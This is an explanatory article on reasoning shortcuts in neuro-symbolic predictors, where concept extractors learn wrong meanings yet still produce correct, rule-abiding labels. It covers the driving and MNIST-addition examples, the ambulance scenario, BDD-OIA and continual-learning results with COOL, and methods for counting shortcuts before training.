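# Reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models: how correct, rule-abiding predictions can rest on wrong concepts, and what can be done

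## What a neuro-symbolic predictor is and how its concepts go wrong

A neuro-symbolic predictor is a machine-learning model that reaches a decision in two steps. First, a neural network takes a raw input, such as a photograph, and estimates which named properties, called concepts, it has. A concept might be a red light, a pedestrian or the digit 4. Then a second component applies rules that people wrote in advance to derive the decision, called the label, from the concepts. This design uses neural networks for perception, which they do well, and leaves the rules, which they follow poorly, to the second component. Because the decision is derived from named concepts, a person can also read and check the reason for it.

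That reason is useful only if the concepts mean what their names suggest. But a network corrected only on its final decisions can learn other meanings for them and still follow every rule and decide correctly. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

### The driving task

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images labelled with what the car may do, to explain the problem. The input $x$ is one image, the concepts are red light and pedestrian, and the label $y$ is either stop or go. (The original task also has green lights, which play no part in the rule.) The prior knowledge $K$, meaning the rules fixed in advance, is that the car stops if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A neural network, called the concept extractor, outputs a probability distribution $p(c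 \mid x)$ over combinations $c$ of concepts. The inference layer then maps concepts to a label.

Because the extractor outputs probabilities, the inference layer has to turn a distribution over concepts into a distribution over labels. The probabilistic way to do this is to add up, for each label, the probability of every concept combination that entails it:

$$p(y \mid x; K) = \frac{1}{Z_x} \sum_{c} \mathbf{1}\{(c,y) \models K\}\; p(c \mid x)$$

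The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{(c,y) \models K\}$ equals 1 when the combination $c$ and the label $y$ satisfy the rules, and 0 otherwise. The constant $Z_x$ makes the label probabilities sum to 1. Here it equals 1 because every combination entails exactly one label.

Suppose the extractor gives a red light probability 0.9 and a pedestrian probability 0.2 for some image, and treats the two as independent given the image (the independence assumption, which many of these models make). Then "both" has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, "red light only" 0.72, "pedestrian only" 0.02 and "neither" 0.08. The first three entail stopping, so P(stop) = 0.18 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.92, or equivalently 1 − 0.08.

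Training adjusts the network so that the correct label becomes more probable. Suppose the image is labelled "stop". A small increase in P(red) raises P(stop) by 0.8 times that increase, because the network gives a probability of 0.8 that there is no pedestrian. A small increase in P(pedestrian) raises P(stop) by only 0.1 times as much. The gradient on the red-light probability is therefore eight times as large, whichever of the two is in the picture. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) contains nearly the same arithmetic for a game that the player wins with a red ball or at least one coin showing heads. The network gives the two coins probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 of heads, and the gradients are 0.4 and 0.05, again a ratio of eight to one. An early bias toward one concept can therefore reinforce itself, though other images may have the opposite effect.

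### Four ways of using the rules

The formula above is the core of the probabilistic predictors, of which DeepProbLog is the best known. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts carry probabilities, by adding neural predicates, which are facts whose probabilities come from a network's output. To answer a query such as "should the car stop?", the program sums over all the ways the uncertain facts could turn out. The sum is differentiable, so the error on the label can be used to train the network. The number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no concept, so DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a circuit that often makes the computation much shorter. Any label that would break the rules gets probability exactly zero, which guarantees that the output follows the rules.

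The semantic loss uses the same sum in the training objective instead of in the model. The network outputs the label as well as the concepts, and training adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the concepts agree with the true label. With the driving numbers, the penalty is −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.08 if the true label is "stop" and −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53 if it is "go". The designer chooses how much weight the penalty gets relative to the ordinary classification loss. The rules are not used after training, so a prediction takes one pass through the network, but nothing stops the network from contradicting the rules on a new image. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) also notes that the semantic loss handles only propositional logic (statements about a fixed list of facts), whereas DeepProbLog works with first-order rules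 that can range over objects.

Logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and replace "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. In the common product version, "a or b" becomes $a + b - ab$, which for the driving example gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same as before. But the result depends on how the rule is written. The redundant condition "red or red" turns 0.9 into 0.99, although the probability of a red light is still 0.9. Marconato and colleagues note this as a general defect of fuzzy logic, in which equivalent rules can yield different training objectives. To predict, a logic tensor network picks the most probable concept combination and then the label that best satisfies the rules. This nearly always gives a rule-abiding answer. However, if the most probable combination is itself forbidden (suppose a further rule said that a light is never both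 red and green), no label can satisfy the rules. Marconato and colleagues describe this exception in one passage but list these networks among the always-consistent designs in another; the passage with the exception is more careful.

During training, abductive learning takes the extractor's best guess at the concepts, searches for the nearest combination that would entail the true label, and trains the extractor on that combination as if a person had supplied it. Suppose an image is labelled "stop" but the extractor has found neither a red light nor a pedestrian. Changing either concept from no to yes would entail the label, and if distance just counts the changes, both options are equally near. The rule doesn't determine which one to choose, so some detail of the distance measure or the search will break the tie. At prediction time, abductive learning applies the rules to the predicted concepts,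 so its outputs obey them. The reasoning step doesn't need to be differentiable.

These differences affect speed and how easily training gets stuck more than what the concepts end up meaning. When the extractor is certain of one combination, all four designs produce a label compatible with the rules. Marconato and colleagues report that probabilistic predictors and the semantic loss, once trained to their optimum, have the same effect on the extractor. The guarantee of compatibility only ties the label to the predicted concepts, so if the extractor mistakenly predicts a red light on an empty road, stopping still follows the rules.

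### Why nobody labels the concepts

One could avoid the problem by labelling the concepts in every training image. Builders mostly skip this because someone would have to label every concept in each image, whereas the decision needs only one label. For some concepts, it is doubtful that anyone could draw up the labels at all. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas et al., 2023; first appeared in 2020) gives the example of a "danger" detector for a self-driving car, for which someone would have to list and categorise every dangerous scenario beforehand.

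Another reason to train on labels alone is that it can work very well. In the standard test, MNIST addition, the input is two images of handwritten digits and the label gives only their sum. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, trained on 30,000 such pairs and got 97.2% of the sums right, against 93.5% for an ordinary neural network without the rule of addition. With only 300 pairs, their model got 67.2%, varying a great deal from run to run, and the ordinary network got 23.6%. They then put the digit-reading network into a program for adding two-digit numbers, with no further training, and it scored 93.4%, close to the result of training on that task directly. A network that had learned scrambled digits could not have done this. It is therefore reasonable to hope that rules and labels will produce the right concepts, as they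 did on this task.

### The shortcut

Marconato and colleagues informally define a reasoning shortcut as a predictor making accurate, rule-abiding label predictions while attaching the wrong meanings to its concepts. (The formal definition, given with the counting of shortcuts, treats the error as a function from true concepts to predicted ones.) The four-row table shows this in the driving task by comparing the intended reading with two others. In one, the extractor reads pedestrians as red lights and never uses the pedestrian concept. In the other, it swaps the pedestrian and red-light concepts.

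| The image shows | Intended concepts | Pedestrians read as red lights | Names swapped | Label in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | none | none | none | go |
| a red light | red light | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| a pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| both | red light, pedestrian | red light | red light, pedestrian | stop |

All three extractors get every label right, and if they are equally confident, they have exactly the same training loss. More data or cleaner data would not help, because the table already contains every combination that can occur and has no noise. The error is visible only in the explanations. For example, if the model that misreads pedestrians stopped for a woman on a crossing, its explanation would be that the light was red. The practical harm occurs when someone relies on such explanations or moves the concepts into a system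 with different rules.

This can happen only if the rules allow the right label to follow from wrong concepts and the network is flexible enough to learn those concepts. For example, if the training set for MNIST addition contained only 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5, a network could read every 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 2 as 4 and 3 as 1. It would still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 4 + 1 = 5.

Reasoning shortcuts can be confused with a better-known failure, in which a network relies on a spurious image feature. Suppose that in the training images the car ahead nearly always has its brake lights on when the traffic light is red, and the extractor has learned to detect red lights by looking for brake lights. An image of a car braking on an open road, labelled "go", contradicts what it has learned, and training on enough such images will correct it. The extractor that reads pedestrians as red lights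 may instead detect people reliably, by their heads and legs, in rain and at night, but give them the wrong label. No correctly labelled street image can contradict this reading under the stop rule, because the rule gives the same answer for a pedestrian as for a red light.

The line is not perfectly sharp. The strange digits in the last example would no longer fit the training set if it included 2 + 2 = 4, so better data coverage removes an error there too. A single network can also have both problems. But the usual remedy for spurious features, collecting more varied images with the same kind of label, does not remove the driving shortcut.

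### Why the names do not fix the meanings

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the programmer names a concept such as `red_light`, but training determines when it applies. `red_light` is just one position in the network's list of outputs, and training would proceed in exactly the same way if it were renamed `concept_1` throughout. That output can therefore come to stand for something other than a red light, even though the rule mentions `red_light`. This often surprises people new to the problem, because in ordinary programming the person who writes the name also decides when it applies.

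Only training connects that position to actual red lights, and training acts on the network only through the labels and the rules. The stop rule treats its two concepts alike, so it gives training no way to distinguish them. A different task could. If the labels were "wait" for a red light and "brake hard" for a pedestrian, an extractor with the names swapped would lead to the wrong label for every image with just one of them, and training would correct the swap. Addition, like the stop rule, treats its two concepts alike. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model with ten outputs for the left digit and ten for the right may use the first ten for the right digit, since the order makes no difference to a sum.

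Cognitive scientists and philosophers have long asked how symbols come to be connected to the things they stand for, a question known as the symbol grounding problem since a 1990 paper by Stevan Harnad. Reasoning shortcuts are a form of this problem in which the failure does not show in the model's predictions. Sudoku is a clear example because its rules do not depend on which digit is which. If all the 3s and 7s in a solved grid are swapped, the grid is still solved. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, permuted the codes for the digits in a trained Sudoku solver and found that it performed identically without retraining.

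### From odd results to a named problem

Marconato and colleagues trace the first observations of reasoning shortcuts to the original DeepProbLog paper of 2018, but the detailed reports are in the extended version of 2019. In one experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues gave the model three images of digits, the third showing the sum of the first two, and no other label. The network quickly learned to read every digit as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0.

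Their coin experiment is more telling. Each image showed two coins and carried the label "same" or "different", and two networks had to learn which coin each should look at and which side was heads. Four solutions fit the labels equally well, because the networks can divide the coins in two ways and can call either side heads. Of 100 runs, 56 found no solution, 11 found the intended one and 33 found one of the others. A quarter of the 44 successful runs therefore found the intended meanings, as expected if all four solutions were equally likely. This is strong evidence that nothing in the training favoured those meanings. In a third experiment, on a simplified poker game, four of ten runs failed, either swapping queens and aces or merging queens and kings. Manhaeve and colleagues do not report how well those runs predicted the outcome of the game, so it is unclear whether the failures were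 shortcuts in the strict sense or just bad training.

SATNet is a network layer that learns logical rules from examples. The original paper reported that it could solve Sudoku from images of the digits, with 63.2% of test puzzles correct. Chang and colleagues found that the training procedure compared the model's output with the answer on all 81 cells, including those already filled in, which leaked the labels of the digit images to the network. When they removed this leak, accuracy fell to 0%. With symbols as input instead of images, it stayed at 97.6%, so the model could reason over symbols but had not learned to map images to them. This is a failure of grounding but not a reasoning shortcut, because the answers were wrong as well.

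Topan and colleagues brought the figure back up to 64.8% without the leak, using a two-step method. They first sorted the digit images into nine groups by appearance, without labels. This grouping indicates which images show the same digit, but not which digit they show. They then learned which digit each group represents along with the rules of Sudoku, using the known answers for the empty cells to determine the assignment.

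The problem got its name and its theory in 2023. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) complained that the field had largely neglected the quality of concepts. They described a loose consensus that the rules ensure good concepts and that any trouble is an artefact of learning. They credited two slightly earlier papers, one by Zenan Li and colleagues and one by a group around Marconato, with showing that this is false, and they added a formula for the number of shortcuts a task admits. Several groups then published results on when shortcuts can and cannot arise. In July 2026, Marconato and colleagues published an overview of the theory and the remedies in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They conclude that changing the neuro-symbolic architecture is not enough to avoid the problem. They note that many benchmark studies have found predictors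 with shortcuts after ordinary training, but say it is difficult to gauge how common these are in real applications.

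## Deciding whether shortcuts matter for an application

Whether a reasoning shortcut matters depends on how people use the model. A model with a shortcut still predicts labels accurately on familiar data, and those labels still follow the rules given the concepts it predicts. But any use that relies on the concepts themselves is at risk, including moving the concept extractor to a system with other rules, reading the concepts as an explanation, and running the model on combinations of concepts missing from the training data.

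In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) prove that training on labels alone does not favor the intended concepts over a shortcut. The probability of the correct label is at its maximum whenever the extractor assigns all its probability to concept combinations compatible with that label, however it divides the probability among them. If the rules change, the intended concepts still give the right label under any correct rules about the same concepts, because they match the scene, but a shortcut does so only if the new rules also ignore the distinction it has lost.

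The first step is to compare the old rules with any the system may get later. An extractor that classifies pedestrians as red lights could safely control the brake lights if the rule is to switch them on for either, but not anything that has to treat the two differently.

### An ambulance that never stops

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with an autonomous ambulance. The ambulance uses the extractor that reads pedestrians as red lights and never predicts a pedestrian, along with a new rule that permits crossing red lights in an emergency. It must still stop for people, so the full rule during an emergency is to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian.

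Suppose a woman steps into the road during an emergency call, and the extractor outputs "red light, no pedestrian". Under the emergency rule, a red light is not a reason to stop, so the inference layer derives "go" and the ambulance drives on with her in the road. The rule is right and the inference layer applied it correctly. The table covers all four scenes and also includes the extractor that swaps the two names.

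| The image shows | Correct action in an emergency | Pedestrians read as red lights | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | go | go |
| a red light | go | go | stop |
| a pedestrian | stop | **go** | **go** |
| both | stop | **go** | stop |

With the first shortcut, the ambulance never stops, because only a predicted pedestrian could make it stop. This might be hard to notice in testing. If 3 in 100 emergency scenes had a person in the road, the ambulance would still choose the right action in 97% of them, which looks like a good result. The swapped extractor is just as dangerous when there is a pedestrian but no red light, but it also stops at every red light during emergencies, so someone would probably notice sooner.

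Training on labelled emergency scenes would correct both extractors, because "stop" for a lone pedestrian contradicts what they have learned. Even then, a model could read every lone pedestrian as "pedestrian and red light" and get all the labels right. The danger comes from reusing an extractor without retraining it. Marconato and colleagues list easy reuse among the main benefits of neuro-symbolic predictors in their 2026 overview.

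### Dashcam images

The 2023 paper that poses the ambulance thought experiment also reports measurements on the full BDD-OIA dataset, which has 16,000 training frames from real driving, four possible actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and 21 yes-or-no concepts. The rules link concepts to actions and to one another; for example, the road is clear if and only if there is no obstacle. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the action labels alone, in ten runs, and tested it on about 4,500 other frames. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, on a scale that goes up to 100.

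The average F1 score was 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. The standard deviation across runs was 0.1 for the actions and 6.2 for the concepts, so runs with nearly the same action score differed considerably in how accurately they predicted the concepts. Comparing the runs' decisions would therefore not have shown which run had the best concepts.

For some actions, the model had mapped every true combination of concepts to the same predicted combination. This is concept collapse, and it is worse than mixing up two names because the predicted concepts then carry no information beyond the action itself. Marconato and colleagues describe confusions between whole combinations. They do not report that this model classified pedestrians as red lights in particular.

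The low score may be partly because the concepts are hard to see, but that doesn't explain all of it, since the extractor reached about 60 when it learned from concept labels. A more serious reservation is that a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense fits the labels as well as any model can. The action score of 71 is far from perfect, so some of the errors here may be ordinary mistakes.

The same authors found a much clearer gap between task and concept performance on handwritten digits. A logic tensor network trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits scored 98.1 on predicting the sums but 0.3 on identifying the digits.

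The BDD-OIA models were not tested under changed rules, so we don't know how they would do in the ambulance. The dataset is also poorly suited to finding out. Annotators marked a red light 5,381 times and a person 163 times, so a model could handle people in a scene badly with little effect on its action score.

### What happens when the task changes

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* tests shortcut concepts on new problems. In continual learning, a model trains on several tasks in sequence. Here, the tasks share the same concepts but use different data. Neural networks tend to lose earlier skills in this setting, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, in which the developer stores a small number of old examples and mixes them into the training on later tasks.

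Marconato and colleagues started with a sequence of nine digit-addition tasks that has no shortcuts. The first task has sums of 0 and 1, the next has sums of 2 and 3, and so on up to 17. After the last task, DeepProbLog without replay got 6.9% of the sums right across all nine tasks. With dark experience replay, which stores old examples along with the earlier model's output scores for them, it got 68.3%. A purely neural model with the same kind of replay got 18.6%, even though 10% of its training examples had concept labels and DeepProbLog had none. Fixed rules help here because the model can't forget how to add the digits, only how to read them.

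The second sequence is designed to allow shortcuts and has just two tasks. The first task contains only four sums of even digits: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. These are four equations in five unknowns, so the reading of one digit fixes the other four. A handwritten 4 looks rather like a 9. If the model reads 4 as 9, it must read 6 as 1, 0 as 5, 8 as 3 and 2 as 7 to get all four sums right. The second task contains all sums of odd digits, which determine how the odd digits must be read but don't constrain the even ones. A model can therefore solve both tasks while reading all ten digits as the five odd ones.

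The model gives wrong sums for most pairs that neither task contained, such as an even digit with an odd one. It misreads every even digit by exactly 5, up or down, so it gets every sum of an even and an odd digit wrong. For example, it reads 4 + 1 as 9 + 1 and answers 10. Among the unseen pairs of even digits, it gets only 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 right, because their errors cancel. It is therefore correct on 4 of the 67 unseen ordered pairs, or about 6%. Marconato and colleagues measured around 7% accuracy for dark experience replay on such pairs, and their plots of predicted against true digits show that replay methods usually learn this shortcut.

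Their third benchmark, CLE4EVR, uses computer-generated images of two objects. The model has to decide whether the objects have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. The ten colours and ten shapes are split across five tasks, with two of each per task and no repeats. To solve a task, the model only has to tell that task's two colours apart. It can use the labels "colour A" and "colour B" for grey and red in the first task, then reuse them for green and blue in the second. To separate all ten colours, it would need an example of each of the 45 mismatched pairs, but the tasks provide only five.

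The authors then tested the models on objects from different tasks, such as a red one beside a pink one, where the right answer was always "neither". Without concept labels, accuracy was around 25%, although the models still did well on the familiar tasks. A model that had reduced ten colours to two names and ten shapes to two would be expected to score about the same. It would give the two objects different colour names half the time and different shape names half the time, so it would answer "neither" about a quarter of the time.

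### Rehearsing concepts instead of labels

Ordinary replay does not help against this, because a shortcut gets the replayed labels right as well. Marconato and colleagues therefore proposed COOL (for "concept-level continual learning"), which replays concepts. It has two parts. First, a few training examples come with concept labels, so that the model learns the intended meanings. Then, for each stored example, COOL also keeps the distribution over concepts that the model predicted at the time, and penalises later versions of the model for departing from it. The added loss is

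$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{COOL}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,\tilde q,y)\in M}\Big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(C\mid x)\,\|\,\tilde q\big) - \beta \log p_\theta(y\mid x;K)\Big]$$

where $M$ is a batch of stored examples and $\tilde q$ is the stored concept distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when they are equal. The second term is ordinary replay of the label $y$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two.

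The paper justifies the first term with a bound. The new model's loss on past tasks exceeds the old model's by at most a constant times the total change in the concept distributions, whatever rules each task uses. So if the old model did well on past tasks and the concepts have barely changed, the new model must also do well on those tasks. The bound doesn't show whether the old concepts were correct, which is why COOL needs the concept labels.

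The results on the two-task addition sequence show this. The table compares COOL with dark experience replay when both get the same share of examples with concept labels.

| Method | Examples with concept labels | Sums right, both tasks | Digits right | Sums right, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark experience replay | 0% | 41.4% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| COOL | 0% | 38.8% | 24.1% | 4.9% |
| Dark experience replay | 1% | 76.2% | 49.3% | 7.3% |
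| COOL | 1% | 67.9% | 77.7% | 53.2% |
| Dark experience replay | 10% | 77.5% | 49.5% | 6.8% |
| COOL | 10% | 70.7% | 80.2% | 57.1% |

Without concept labels, COOL does no better than dark experience replay, because the concepts it preserves are wrong. Both methods also get most of the familiar sums wrong in this setting, and results vary widely between runs, so these two rows are not clear examples of shortcuts. With labels on 1% of the examples, about 30 per task, COOL does better. Dark experience replay gets about half the digits right, as one would expect if it reads the odd digits correctly and the even ones wrongly. It saw correct labels for some even digits during the first task, but training on the second task overwrote what it had learned from them. On CLE4EVR, where 1% means about 12 examples per task, COOL's advantage is larger, at roughly 60 percentage points for both concepts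 and unseen combinations.

Anyone choosing between these models by accuracy on familiar data would choose the wrong one for reuse. COOL scores lower in the column for both tasks but much higher on unseen pairs. The gap between familiar and unseen accuracy is widest for a variant of dark experience replay that also stores the true labels. With 10% concept labels, it got 82.1% of the familiar sums right and 5.0% of the unseen ones.

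### Explanations and proofs

Shortcuts can matter for an application even if its rules and data never change, because people may rely on the concepts' names to understand its decisions. For example, the car may stop for a pedestrian while its explanation names a red light that is not there. The explanation is accurate in one respect, because the red-light output did cause the stop. Methods that trace a decision back to the concepts behind it would confirm this, but they don't check whether a concept's name matches what it detects.

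A wrong explanation misleads whoever acts on it. Suppose the car brakes for a shop-window mannequin and the log records a red light as the reason. An engineer would examine the traffic-light detection, which may be working perfectly. If the concepts have collapsed, as found on BDD-OIA, the log could record the same reason for every stop, so reading it would be a waste of time.

Formal verification has a similar weakness. A verifier tries to prove that a model has some property for all inputs, and the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues takes as its example whether a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. The difficulty is that nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a pedestrian is. If the verifier uses the model's own pedestrian concept instead, it checks the first of these statements, while the public cares about the second:

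1. If the extractor predicts a pedestrian in the image, the vehicle stops.
2. If there is a pedestrian in the image, the vehicle stops.

The second statement follows from the first only if the extractor predicts a pedestrian whenever there is one, and a shortcut can prevent that. In the extreme case of the ambulance, the extractor never predicts a pedestrian, so the first statement has no exceptions and the proof succeeds, even though the vehicle never stops in an emergency. With the names swapped, the proof also succeeds, but it shows that the ambulance stops at red lights.

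Verification is still useful because it can find errors in the rules. A verifier could also use a pedestrian detector from a separate model trained and tested on labelled pedestrians, and the proof would then be as reliable as that detector. The overview reports no experiment on this problem, but its argument is logical and does not depend on one.

### Where a shortcut does no harm

Some applications need only the final label. For example, a system might spend years reading two handwritten digits from the same kind of form and recording their sum, with nobody looking at the digits themselves. Marconato and colleagues note in their short 2023 paper that a shortcut by definition does not reduce accuracy on the training task, so this system loses nothing by having one. Correcting the shortcut could even be a mistake, because concept labels cost money and, on the two-task addition sequence, the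 methods with worse concepts got more of the familiar sums right.

This condition requires familiar combinations of concepts, not just familiar-looking images. The digit reader that reads 4 as 9 would fail on a form that paired a 4 with a 1, even if the handwriting were the same. Its answer would still be the correct sum of the digits it predicted, so a check for rule violations would not catch the error. The driving shortcut is safer because only a change of rule can expose it. A builder who wants to rely on this exemption therefore needs to know which combinations will occur in use and whether anyone will later want the concepts for another purpose.

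These studies don't show how often shortcuts affect real systems. The two-task addition sequence and CLE4EVR were designed to allow shortcuts, so their results show only how bad the damage can be. BDD-OIA is closer to practice because its images come from real roads, but the researchers wrote the rules and tested on recorded frames, with no vehicle acting on the decisions. None of the studies examines a deployed system, so a builder has no base rate and has to examine the rules and data of the particular task.

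## Counting the shortcuts before training

Before training, a builder can count the ways a network could assign meanings to its concepts and still get every training label right. This requires only the rules and a list of the concept combinations in the training data. One of these assignments is always the intended one, and the rest are shortcuts. For small tasks, the count takes a few lines of arithmetic. Programs can handle larger tasks, though they don't all count the same thing.

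### From networks to maps

The counting method comes from the 2023 paper in which Marconato and colleagues described the ambulance. Suppose an image depends on a true combination of concepts $g$ and on style, such as handwriting or weather, which doesn't affect the label. If the extractor always gives the same answer for the same $g$, the method can replace it with a much simpler object, a function $\alpha$ from true combinations to predicted ones, called the concept remapping. The intended remapping is the identity, $\alpha(g) = g$. The extractor that reads pedestrians as red lights maps "pedestrian" and "both" to "red light" and leaves the other two combinations unchanged.

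Let $\beta(c)$ be the label that the rules derive from a combination $c$. A remapping fits the training data if $\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$ for every $g$ in the support, the set of true combinations that occur in training. The number of deterministic shortcuts is then

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbf{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for all}\ g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)\} \; - \; 1$$

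where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of remappings that the network can learn. The 1 at the end removes the identity, which always fits. The task admits deterministic shortcuts whenever $N$ is greater than zero.

The count depends on the rules (through $\beta$), the support, the network's architecture (through $\mathcal{A}$), and the training objective, which sets the condition inside the braces. When training uses labels alone, any map that gives the correct labels satisfies this condition. Fewer maps would satisfy it if the objective also penalised merging two combinations.

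The count is exact only under idealised assumptions. The image must contain enough information to recover the true concepts, so a pedestrian hidden by fog violates this assumption. The rules must give exactly one label for each combination of concepts, and the model's list of concepts must match the real one. A count of zero also does not rule out wrong concepts in a network whose training has not reached the optimum.

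The formula leaves out extractors that spread probability over several readings. Counting them would be pointless because, in a probabilistic predictor, any mixture of two fitting maps also gets the labels right, so two such maps give infinitely many mixtures. Some predictors can't represent all of these mixtures. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions above, every optimum of a probabilistic predictor is a mixture of deterministic optima.

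### Three tasks worked by hand

The driving rule is a logical OR: stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Two yes-or-no concepts give four combinations, and a map can send each to any of the four, so there are $4^4 = 256$ maps. Only "neither" entails "go", so a fitting map must send "neither" to itself. The other three combinations entail "stop", and each can go to any of those three. That makes $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ fitting maps. One leaves every combination unchanged, and the other 26 are shortcuts. Five of the 26 rearrange the three "stop" combinations, and the other 21 merge some of them.

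Suppose the extractor is disentangled, so that each predicted concept can depend only on its own true concept. Each output then has four possible behaviours: copy the true value, invert it, always answer "yes" or always answer "no". On an empty road with the label "go", both outputs have to be "no". When there is a red light but no pedestrian, the pedestrian output is still "no", so the red-light output has to be "yes" to make the car stop. Likewise, the pedestrian output has to be "yes" when there is a pedestrian but no red light. Both outputs must therefore copy their true values, which leaves no shortcuts.

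XOR is the rule that the label is "yes" when exactly one of the two concepts is present. Two combinations share each label, so $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$ maps give the correct labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts. A disentangled extractor still has one shortcut, inverting both concepts. If exactly one concept is present, exactly one is still present after both are inverted, so the label doesn't change.

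| Rule, with every combination in the training data | Possible maps | Maps that fit | Shortcuts | Shortcuts, disentangled extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two concepts | 256 | 27 | 26 | 0 |
| XOR of two concepts | 256 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| OR of two concepts, plus a third that the rule ignores | 16,777,216 | 186,624 | 186,623 | 3 |

The last row is the driving task with green lights added back. The rule doesn't constrain the green-light output, so even a disentangled extractor can invert it or make it constant. If a later system will need a concept that the current rules ignore, developers can tell from this count, before training, that training on labels won't supply it.

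The zero in the first row usually doesn't apply to a driving network, because such a network tends to look at the whole image and predict all its concepts together. Its red-light output can therefore respond to pedestrians, and the relevant count is 26. Concepts are easier to separate in digit tasks, where a builder can cut the image in two and run the same classifier on each half.

"Disentangled" can also mean either that all positions share one classifier or that each position has its own. In three-bit XOR, the label is "yes" if an odd number of bits are 1. A shared classifier has no shortcuts, because inverting all three bits turns an odd number of 1s into an even number. If each position has its own classifier, there are three shortcuts, one for each pair of bits that can be inverted without changing the label.

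The two training sums from the earlier example, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, show how missing data allow shortcuts. One shared classifier reads every digit and can answer 0 to 9. It can read 4 as any of the ten digits if it reads 5 as the digit that brings the total to 9. It can read 3 as anything from 0 to 5, which determines how it must read 2. So $10 \times 6 = 60$ of the 10,000 possible assignments for the four digits fit both sums. One is correct, and the other 59 are shortcuts, including the scrambled reading from that example.

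Sharing the classifier does not change the number of fitting maps here. A network that read each pair as a whole would also have ten ways to get 9 and six ways to get 5. The two sums have no digit in common, so the shared classifier's reading of one does not restrict its reading of the other. If the training data also contained the sums in reverse order, 5 + 4 and 2 + 3, the whole-pair network could read each order differently and would have $10^2 \times 6^2 = 3{,}600$ fitting maps, while the shared classifier would still have 60.

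This count covers only the four digits that occur. Read literally, the formula also counts every possible treatment of the six unseen digits, which multiplies 60 by a million. Either convention is valid, but a published count means little unless the reader knows which one it uses. Including unseen cases also raises the count in the driving task if no training image shows both a red light and a pedestrian. The map may then send "both" anywhere, so the number of fitting maps rises from 27 to $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 = 36$. The nine additional maps all send "both" to "neither", so they are correct on every training image and fail only when both hazards appear.

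### Why the numbers explode

In the OR task, three combinations shared a label and contributed a factor of $3^3$. In general, if $M$ combinations share a label and all of them occur in training, each can go to any of the $M$, so that label multiplies the count by $M^M$. For an unrestricted extractor and full support, Marconato and colleagues therefore get

$$\text{fitting maps} = \prod_{y} M_y^{M_y}$$

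where $M_y$ is the number of combinations with label $y$. The factor is 4 for two combinations, 256 for four and 10 billion for ten. A driving rule that stops the car for any of four hazards has 15 combinations with the label "stop", and $15^{15}$ is about $4 \times 10^{17}$.

Ordinary MNIST addition has 100 pairs of digits. One pair sums to 0, two sum to 1, and so on up to ten pairs that sum to 9, after which the counts fall again. A network that reads both digits together can map each pair to any pair with the same sum, so about $5 \times 10^{78}$ maps fit the training data, even though the data contain every pair. With a shared digit classifier, exactly one map fits, because the data include 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9, and in each of these sums twice the predicted digit must equal twice the true digit.

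So the same rule with the same data can have an astronomical number of shortcuts or none, depending on the architecture. The size of the count is therefore a poor measure of danger, and it doesn't give the probability that a network will learn a shortcut. If training picked among the fitting maps at random, a network would learn the intended OR concepts once in 27 runs. The coin experiment with DeepProbLog did about match random choice, with the intended solution in a quarter of the successful runs. But networks learn some maps more readily than others, and a network is more likely to read a 4 that looks like a 9 as a 9 than as a 0. A builder can safely use the count to learn whether there are any shortcuts and, if there are, which distinctions the fitting maps fail to preserve.

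### Counting by program: countrss

The product formula does not apply to disentangled extractors, because a map that changes the reading of one digit changes it in every sum. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program for this case, countrss, which counts shortcuts from the rules and the support, without a trained model. It comes with rsbench, the paper's collection of tasks and concept-quality measures.

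The program represents a map as a matrix of zeros and ones. For a digit classifier, the matrix has a row for each true digit and a column for each possible reading. $A_{ij} = 1$ means the classifier reads digit $i$ as $j$. Every row must contain exactly one 1, since the classifier gives one answer per digit.

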